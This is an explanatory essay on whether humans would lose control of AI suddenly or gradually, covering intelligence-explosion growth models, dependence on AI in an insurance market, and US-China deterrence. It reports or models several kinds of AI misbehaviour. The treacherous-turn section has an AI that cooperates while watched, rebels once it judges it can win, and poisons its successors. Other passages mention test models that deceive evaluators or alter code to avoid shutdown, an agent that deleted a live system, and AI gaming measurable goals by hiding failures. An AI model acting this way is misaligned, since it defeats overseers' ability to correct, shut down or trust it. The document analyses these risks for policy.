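# Whether loss of control over AI would come at a sharp threshold or gradually, and what each would mean for rival states

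## What losing control means, and what could be sharp about it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer prevent, correct or reverse what AI systems do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), a review of the evidence for policymakers, traces this worry back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. California's Senate Bill 53 now counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must report, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act treats it as a systemic risk.

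People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether it would come suddenly or gradually. On the threshold picture, the risk stays low until AI passes some level of capability, usually said to be the full automation of AI research, and then jumps. On the gradual picture, the risk (or the loss of control itself) grows in small steps, none of them decisive. The disagreement affects how the United States and China should deal with each other, because a state that expects to see a threshold coming can plan to stop short of it.

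### From a 13-hour outage to extinction

In an everyday case from December 2025, a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software by itself) had a routine bug to fix at Amazon's cloud-computing business. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient repair, and a service went down for 13 hours. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that the agent was working as designed.

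In the extreme case, an AI system pursues goals nobody intended, hides what it is doing, copies itself onto other machines and defeats every attempt to shut it down. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Whether the outage counts as loss of control depends on the definition. The European code describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the outage. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, which rules it out. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to resolve such differences by distinguishing degrees of loss of control. They work at Apollo Research, a group that studies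 dangerous behaviour in AI models. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, which is (after inflation) the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The outage belongs here, as does an AI shopping agent that bought something when its user had only asked for the cheapest option.
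- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all of them end in human extinction.

The scale helps sort outcomes, but it can't settle whether control would be lost suddenly or gradually. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) separately, but they used the same economic estimate for both, so their graph can't show a mild but permanent loss. They also left out the slow disempowerment of humanity because its economic cost was too uncertain to estimate. Yet humanity could lose control permanently without dying out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), whose framework is based on the difference between "extremely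 costly" and "impossible" recovery, allows for futures in which people survive with no influence over anything that matters.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that defeat oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions because they trust the systems or because their competitors have already done so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on the active kind, arguing that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both kinds in one definition. Active loss of control need not be sudden, because an AI system could undermine its overseers little by little over years.

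### Four things that can each be sudden or gradual

Much of the argument about "sharpness" conflates four separate questions: whether AI capability grows smoothly or in a leap, whether human oversight fails within hours or weakens over years, whether the harm arrives all at once or builds up, and whether there is a point after which nothing can be undone, which people may or may not notice as they pass it.

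Two historical episodes show how far these can diverge. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers both as analogies, and the table compares them with two hypothetical AI cases.

| Case | Growth in capability | Failure of oversight | Harm | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flash Crash" of US shares, 2010 | Gradual, over years of automation | Sudden, within minutes | Sudden, and mostly brief | None |
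| Military coup in Chile, 1973 | No leap | Sudden, in a day | Drawn out over 17 years | None in the strict sense, but very hard to reverse |
| Takeover by an AI far beyond human ability | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden | Sudden, perhaps before anyone notices |
| Slow dependence on AI in the economy and the state | Gradual | Gradual | Gradual | Possible, and unmarked |

Before the Flash Crash, trading firms had spent years moving to high-speed algorithms. Then a single large sell order triggered the algorithms to sell in response to one another, and almost $1 trillion of market value was lost and mostly recovered in under half an hour. So a gradual build-up can end in a sudden failure. Chin classifies the episode as gradual loss of control because of the long build-up, though someone watching only the last few minutes would have called it sudden. The episode is weak evidence about the worst cases,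 because the market recovered.

The Chilean coup came when the army became willing to overthrow President Salvador Allende, not when it acquired new weapons. Bengio and colleagues similarly name three conditions for losing control of AI: the system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A jump in any of these could produce a sudden failure. For example, a model whose abilities haven't changed becomes more dangerous when somebody connects it to a power grid.

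Slow dependence is the hardest case to observe. Stix and colleagues say loss of control could be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost, least of all beforehand. This is partly because control isn't a single quantity. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that it is relative to a particular group and level. A defence ministry might lose control of its targeting software while the government keeps control of the war, or a company might keep control of a model that its government can no longer restrain.

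### Sharp in capability, fast in time

A threshold is a claim about capability. It is easy to mistake it for a claim about the calendar. Write *c* for the level of AI capability, *R* for the risk of losing control at that level, and *t* for time. Then

rate at which risk rises = d*R*/d*t* = (d*R*/d*c*) × (d*c*/d*t*).

The factor d*R*/d*c* is how much more dangerous each extra bit of capability makes things, and a threshold is a place where it is very large. The factor d*c*/d*t* is how quickly capability is growing. (This is a simplification, since *R* also depends on how good oversight is and on where people deploy the system.)

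Sharpness and speed can occur separately. Suppose AI takes 20 years to reach a sharp threshold. Experience with weaker systems would still give little warning of what lies past it. Now suppose the risk rises by one percentage point per step, and AI takes 30 steps in a month. Each step would help predict the next, but no government could use that information in time. Knowing where the threshold lies would help with sharpness, while the remedy for speed is to slow AI development or make decisions faster.

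An intelligence explosion, in which automated AI research speeds up further AI research, would be fast but not necessarily sharp. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that methods of control that work on today's systems may not work on systems several orders of magnitude more capable, and that rapid growth leaves little time to invent new ones. This is a reason to expect a fast explosion to be sharp too. *The Manhattan Trap* also argues that slow gains would be unlikely to give one state a decisive military advantage, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread.

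### Who holds which picture

According to Bollinger and colleagues, the founding literature of AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. The reasoning is that control is a contest, and a long record of restraining weaker opponents is little guide to what happens with the first one that can outwit every restraint. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this view of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compare controlling it against its will to small children controlling an adult, and conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it arrived. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the critical point a little earlier, at what they call an intelligence recursion, when many AIs do AI research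 with no people involved.

Several sources support the gradual picture. Bollinger and colleagues adopt it and cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who argue that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over society without any AI seeking power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says loss of control is "most likely to emerge gradually rather than instantaneously" and proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote it, went further in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) and described the erosion of oversight as already under way. The examples in the *Q&A* don't quite support this, because they are of models in research settings that deceive evaluators or alter code to avoid shutdown. They are evidence of what AI systems will do in a test, but reveal little about how much authority people have handed over.

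The gradual and sharp-threshold views of losing control are closer than they look. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes an "accumulative" path on which threats and weaknesses build up until they reach a trigger point and control is lost. This path also has a threshold, but in accumulated damage rather than in capability. As for a capability threshold, Bengio and colleagues found no consensus among experts on what combination or level of capabilities would be enough.

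The line between the camps can be blurred. Bollinger and colleagues cite *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, for the threshold view. But in a 2026 podcast conversation reported in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell said of the moment when AI can achieve its objectives regardless of what people want, "These are not sharp transitions". He still spoke of a "loss-of-control transition", after which people have no say in what happens. These statements are consistent, because the change between two very different conditions can be gradual.

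Russell also described an earlier transition that is much harder to see, when the time left before AI reaches the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time needed to work out how to control it. Most of the people he talks to say this has already happened, but that is an impression, since nobody knows either length of time. The transition could also be reversed if governments or companies slowed AI development enough.

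### Threats, dilemmas and trust

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening a response whose harm to them would outweigh what they would gain. The opponent has to believe the threat and know what would trigger it. A red line is a state's announcement of the action or level of development that will trigger its response. Red lines are easiest to defend where both sides can see a crossing, so they suit a sharp threshold. If loss of control comes gradually, a rival can advance by steps that are each too small to be worth a crisis. This matters for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival.

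Game theory has two simple models of the choice between racing and holding back: the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are for one state, and higher is better. The assurance-game numbers come from Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma. Changing one payoff from 2 to 12 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

| This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
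|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does (12 against 10, or 1 against 0), so both race and get 1, even though both would get 10 if they held back. In the assurance game, a state does best to match its rival, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the rival to hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the average payoff is 10*p* for restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds one in nine. With other payoffs, the required probability could be far higher.

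The two games differ only in what a state gets by racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma it wins supremacy, and in an assurance game it probably loses control of what it has built. Russell says the heads of the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that stopped alone would go out of business. He adds that two of the heads have said they would stop if everyone else did. That offer is consistent with either game. To tell which one they are in, we would need to know whether a company would still want to race once the others had stopped.

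### A shared catastrophe, an unshared victory

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for two rival states: one wins safely, the other wins safely, or a catastrophe ruins both. The paper calls uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" because it threatens its developer as much as anyone else. Rendall and colleagues observe that at most one side can win, while all of humanity could lose control.

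This doesn't by itself make restraint rational. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If subordination to China is as bad as losing control, the United States builds. But suppose losing control is *k* times as bad as subordination, and China's project would carry the same 10% risk. Counting subordination as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.1*k* from building and 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9) from abstaining. Abstaining is better once *k* exceeds 2.25, which is plausible if losing control could mean extinction.

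The example treats the 10% as a single gamble taken on the brink of superintelligence, which assumes a sharp threshold. Two rivals who believed this could compete fairly safely up to the brink, and would need to agree only on where it was and not to cross it. If one side thought the brink was further away than it was, that side could carry both over it. If the same 10% were spread over a hundred small advances, each advance would benefit the side that made it and add about a tenth of a percentage point to a danger both share, so stopping would never look urgent.

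## The theoretical case for a threshold: AI that automates AI research

The best-known argument for a threshold is that AI will one day do AI research, and that progress will then outrun the people who started it. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a machine with human abilities "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this might happen. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left one step implicit, which is that the better machine must then design an even better one.

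Computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec later wrote equations for this loop, though in their version the AI sped up the improvement of computer chips. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits David Chalmers with the first comprehensive treatment of the subject in a respected philosophy journal, which appeared only in 2010. Hutter also distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, because making a machine think faster doesn't by itself make it more intelligent.

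Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) brought the idea into the national security debate in *Superintelligence Strategy*. To illustrate their intelligence recursion, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, nominally the labour of a million researchers. They suppose that this speeds up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

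The workforce in this example is plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI uses around 500,000 on a research task that takes a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though the paper allows for the figure being ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems.

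Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start a recursion at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They argue that controlling a recursion requires controlling its first step, and existing safeguards aren't reliable enough even for existing systems. Nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking disaster, and a failure may be irreversible. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, say that automated research could severely increase the risk of losing control, but they don't call that outcome the default.

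The argument requires both that automated research would produce very fast growth and that this growth would lead to loss of control. Most of the technical work is on the first claim.

### When research feeds on itself

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because better machines may also face harder problems. Economists have a standard model for this, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

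growth rate of *A* = θ × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, measured by how much research work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. *E* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is 1 if doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists call the ratio *r* = λ/β the returns to research effort. In steady growth, each doubling of effort brings *r* doublings of the software level.

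While people do all the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does a share *f* of the research, and that human effort *H* stays fixed:

*E* = *H*^(1−*f*) × *A*^*f*

Putting this into the first equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*f*λ − β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if *f*λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *f* is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 1.2, AI has to do more than 83% of the research before growth accelerates. If *r* is 2, anything over half is enough. If *r* is below 1, even full automation isn't enough.

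Under full automation, each doubling of *A* takes 0.89 times as long as the one before if *r* is 1.2, and 0.71 times as long if *r* is 2. If the first doubling takes 6 months and *r* is 1.2, the doublings take 6, 5.3, 4.8 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 55 months. If *r* is 2, it adds up to about 20 months. Taken literally, this means the software becomes infinitely good at the end of that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and treats the infinity as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over earlier. If *r* is 0.83, each doubling takes longer than the one before (6 months, 6.9, 8.0), so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

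Very little happens when AI crosses the point where *f* > 1/*r*, even though the condition looks like a threshold. The table shows how long the tenth doubling takes if AI's share of research stays fixed and the first doubling takes 6 months in every case.

| Share of research done by AI | Tenth doubling if *r* = 1.2 | Tenth doubling if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 7.4 months | 4 weeks |
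| 83% | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 2.1 months | 8 days |

In the middle column, growth changes from fading to self-reinforcing at 83%, but the numbers on either side are close together. Someone inside the laboratory would notice nothing that week, because the difference shows only several doublings later.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar condition without assuming full automation. On their rough calibration, acceleration sustains itself once each extra point on a standard index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the recent gain is about 9% per point and think it has been rising.

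### The last human tasks

The formula for *E* assumes that abundant machine work can make up for scarce human work without limit, which may overstate AI's contribution. Real research may include essential tasks that only people can do, such as judging which results to trust. Progress would then be limited by how fast people did those tasks, however many AIs were writing code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this in. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks and machine labour is unlimited, research output can't exceed the output of the human workforce alone multiplied by

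(1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The number σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another, and it is zero if extra work can't make up for any of the shortfall. The ceilings below follow from the formula, and 0.61 is the value of σ in Tadepalli's calibration.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
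| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |
| 100% | none | none |

If AI automates any fixed share of research below 100%, research effort eventually stops rising while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows. The share needed to sustain an explosion therefore rises gradually towards 100%. The ceiling on research effort also rises far more between 90% and 99% automation than between zero and 90%. This is the best theoretical support for strategists who single out full automation, because the effect of automating more research, though continuous, could increase very sharply near the end.

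In practice, the share would keep changing. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain human, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. AI must also become more efficient to run, because automating more tasks spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly. Each requirement has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the spread of automation (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), and gets an explosion in 49% of simulations. If this is right, an explosion could start while humans still do some of the research, and a government that waits for full automation before sabotaging a rival may act too late.

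Acceleration could also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They consider an AI that is good at improving only some of the algorithms used in training. Suppose two necessary processes cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that one free, the total cost only halves.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe *r* for fully automated AI research, so researchers infer it by comparing past growth in research effort with past growth in software efficiency.

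Epoch AI puts most weight on its figure for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because its developers record both their tests of proposed changes and the resulting gains in playing strength. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, are above 1, but each rests on a single data point for progress. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, say that this argument and their own both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, and colleagues, so the Forethought work does not independently confirm Epoch AI's findings.

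*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 | not given | Epoch AI |
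| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of AI software | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Three fields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 3.21 across the fields | Ho and Whitfill |

These estimates of *r* could be too low or too high. Most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise *r*. But the estimates also come from years when companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. The rate of past progress is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten, and most of the gains may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, automated researchers would have to produce better data too.

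The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and find that progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is odd, since Ord and Tadepalli both assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. With λ set to 1 and the same *r*, progress still becomes ten times faster, but in about 23 months.

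Davidson and Houlden also try to allow for the physical limits of software. They guess that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The "decade in a year" of Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore near the top of what these sympathetic modellers expect from software alone.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

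AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. In a software-only explosion, the number of automated researchers multiplies but the stock of chips stays the same.

A fixed stock of chips has the same effect in the equation for *E* as fixed human labour. If experiments carry a weight of 40% in research, automating every researcher brings *f* only to 60%, and *r* has to exceed 1.67. If chips and labour can't replace each other at all, a fixed stock of chips limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are.

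In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the baseline version, labour readily replaces computing power, and an explosion is plausible. In the other version, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, labour can hardly replace computing power at all, and a software-only explosion looks unlikely. Chan and colleagues explain that better algorithms don't change this second result, because they let experiments run on less computing power but reduce the computing power needed to train the largest models in the same proportion, so the experiments have to grow again to keep up.

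The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. In some cases, researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models. But some of the most valuable innovations show large gains only at large scale. Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because new hardware made new algorithms worth trying. The evidence doesn't settle the question, and Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't include this bottleneck.

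A shortage of chips wouldn't rule out acceleration, because AI could also help design and finance more of them. But this feedback loop would be slower and depend on factories and data centres that take years to build. Rival states would have a much better chance of detecting it early.

### The treacherous turn

Even smooth growth in capability could end in a sudden loss of control if AI systems have aims of their own. An AI whose aims conflict with those of its makers does better to cooperate while they can still switch it off or retrain it, and the more capable it is, the better it will understand this. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The AI's aims needn't be sinister. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the usual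 explanation that power and resources are useful for almost any goal.

A small rise in capability can turn an obedient AI into a rebellious one. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the AI, getting caught is worth 0, and a future of continued obedience is worth *v*. Rebelling has the higher expected value when the chance of success, *q*, which rises with capability, is greater than *v*. If *v* is 0.6, the AI behaves perfectly when *q* is 0.55 and tries to take over when *q* is 0.65. Unlike the growth model, this gives a direct reason to expect a threshold in capability.

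It also makes a clean record less reassuring, because an AI that is waiting for its chance would have a clean record too. Researchers can still test the argument, because an AI of this kind should behave worse when it believes nobody is watching.

The calculation assumes a single AI that judges its chances well. If there were many AIs with different aims that made different mistakes, some would probably act too early and fail, which would warn people. An AI that expects its makers to replace it within months has less to gain from obedience, so *v* is low and it may act even when its odds are poor. Automated research would make replacement very frequent. Better security and monitoring can also move the threshold, because they lower *q* at any given level of capability.

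An AI that expects a successor could take the quieter option of shaping it. Ord warns that one AI with the wrong aims could corrupt every system that comes after it, and Chan and colleagues have a similar worry about "poisoned" development. This possibility connects the two arguments for a threshold, because successors that inherit the sabotaging AI's aims could defeat their overseers even if the sabotaging AI never could.

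### From fast growth to lost control

The growth model describes how quickly capability rises but has no term for the risk of losing control, so that risk need not jump when growth becomes self-reinforcing.

For control, the size of the initial speed-up can matter more than whether *r* is above or below 1. If *r* is 1.2, AI does all the research, and the first doubling takes 6 months, the result is an explosion, and ten doublings take about 38 months. If *r* is only 0.83, but the switch to AI researchers initially makes progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, growth slows from then on, yet ten doublings take only about 12 months. Overseers would have far less time in the second case, even though it isn't an explosion.

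Speed does make control harder. At the pace that Chan and colleagues project after 17 months, software doubles about every two weeks, so it would improve around a hundredfold during a three-month safety review, compared with 1.6-fold at the starting pace. Fast growth can also make the jumps between models larger. Training runs can take three months or more, and if developers can't shorten them, each new model will be further ahead of the last. Ord argues that such jumps would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Fast growth could plausibly lead to a sharp threshold in this way, but that depends on how developers train and release models.

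The second link might not hold either. In most of these models *A* measures efficiency, and Ord remarks that they describe a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. A million copies of an AI that can't deceive its overseers may produce more work than anyone can check, but that is a different problem from one AI that can outwit everybody. Ord adds that the copies could also work on raising intelligence, so the models may understate what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe an acceleration confined to narrow skills, where AI becomes superb at optimising algorithms but improves much more slowly at other things, possibly including dealing with people.

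AI labour could also speed up safety research. Advocates of rapid development emphasise this, with some justification, because researchers learn more about controlling advanced systems when they have such systems to study. But somebody has to check the results. Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight of AI by AI remains unsolved, and that people may lose the expertise to spot problems as they withdraw from the research. Ord expects a recursion to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, partly because companies and societies still need time to deliberate.

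The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues depends largely on the recursion running at full speed. Developers could stop after each doubling to run tests, or governments could cap the monthly growth in capability, which is one of the restrictions Ord lists. Either measure could make the risk much lower without changing the returns to research. Anthropic asked in June 2026 for the option of a coordinated slowdown, but in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gives such a slowdown "zero chance".

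Pauses also work only while people can still impose them. If the AI has its own aims and is waiting to act on them, slower recursive self-improvement gives its overseers more time to discover this, but it doesn't remove the point at which rebelling would serve those aims. Passing one such point safely wouldn't end the danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the catastrophic risks of AI are "not one-shot" and could materialise long after AI has matched people in every field.

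## The theoretical case for gradual loss: dependence and accumulated damage

People could also lose control of AI gradually through ordinary competition alone, without an intelligence explosion or an AI waiting for its chance to rebel. Organisations would hand tasks to AI because each handover made sense at the time, and would end up depending on it so heavily that they couldn't take the tasks back.

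### Four steps in an insurance market

Suppose 20 insurers each employ 400 people to assess claims. An AI system becomes able to settle routine claims faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes than the staff, so some insurers start using it.

Firms that don't hand work to AI then lose business to those that do. An insurer that still puts a person on every claim has to charge more, and customers leave. The same pressure applies to supervision, because an insurer whose staff check every AI decision is slower than one whose staff check one in a hundred. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect strict human oversight to become such a disadvantage that some firms can no longer compete. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that institutions in general rationally cut out human judgement once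 it looks like an expensive bottleneck.

Next, skills and fallback systems decay. Experienced assessors retire, and nobody trains successors. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. The supply of assessors can therefore start shrinking before AI can do their work, which increases the need for AI to do it.

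Finally, switching the AI off becomes too costly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense cost. They add that once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI to keep up. The table gives invented figures for one insurer, and its last column includes rehiring, retraining and the savings the insurer would give up.

| Year | Assessors left | Expected harm from keeping the AI | Cost of going back to people |
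|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 4 | 150 | $8 million | $25 million |
| 8 | 10 | $60 million | $200 million |

In every year shown, going back costs more than it would save, so the insurer keeps the AI while the expected harm grows sixtyfold. If it had known in year 1 what was coming, it could have avoided the problem for $2 million. The insurer keeps the AI only because the cost of going back stays higher than the harm. An insurer could hold that cost down by keeping 100 assessors in practice, but it would be paying for something its rivals do without.

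People can depend on AI without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

### From one market to a whole society

If one insurance market went wrong, governments, courts and customers could still correct it. Anyone who argues that control would be lost gradually has to explain why those checks would weaken too.

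Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that trial and error makes AI much better at achieving goals people can measure than at achieving what they actually care about. An insurer, for example, can count complaints more easily than it can measure whether it treated customers fairly, so its AI might reduce complaints by discouraging customers from making them. Christiano's own example is law enforcement that lowers reported crime by hiding its failures. People could keep correcting the measures for a while, but the system would eventually become too complex for them to correct without more AI, which would itself be pursuing a measurable goal.

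Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people because both have needed people's labour. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand. Insurers compete for customers because customers have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments educate their citizens partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, these incentives would weaken even without any change in the law.

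People might keep a comfortable income while their share of economic decisions shrank towards nothing, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses could outbid them. Trouble in one part of society would also spread to others. For instance, insurers that profited from AI could spend some of the profits lobbying against a rule requiring human assessors.

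Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence. An accumulative one begins with many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, which together make society less able to absorb shocks. Eventually a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. Kasirzadeh connects harms that researchers usually treat as separate and as less than existential. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different ending, in which nothing needs to collapse and the economy may even be booming.

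Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, describe much the same path as "erosion of control". They list it alongside two other ways to lose control: somebody deliberately unleashes a powerful AI, or automated research (the "intelligence recursion") advances faster than its safeguards. So although they single out the recursion, they accept that control could also be lost without one. Their proposed remedy is poorly suited to erosion, because threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project does not stop firms at home from becoming dependent on AI.

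### The capability-control gap

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a general way to express the worry:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap *G* widens whenever *C*<sub>AI</sub> grows faster than *C*<sub>control</sub>. This can happen at any level of capability, even if AI doesn't surpass people in every field.

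The formula doesn't measure how dangerous a given gap is. Suppose the insurer's AI makes 10,000 risky decisions a day and its staff can check 12,000. A year later, the AI makes 15,000 and the staff can check 16,000. The gap (decisions minus checking capacity) has widened from −2,000 to −1,000, but the staff can still check everything. At another insurer, the AI makes 20,000 such decisions a day and the staff can check only 10,000, year after year. The gap stays at 10,000, and half the decisions go unchecked.

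Even this comparison works only because both quantities are measured in decisions per day. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither capability nor control has an agreed measure, so outside such simple cases nobody can subtract one from the other. They also say that the gap does not give a universal safety threshold or a probability of catastrophe.

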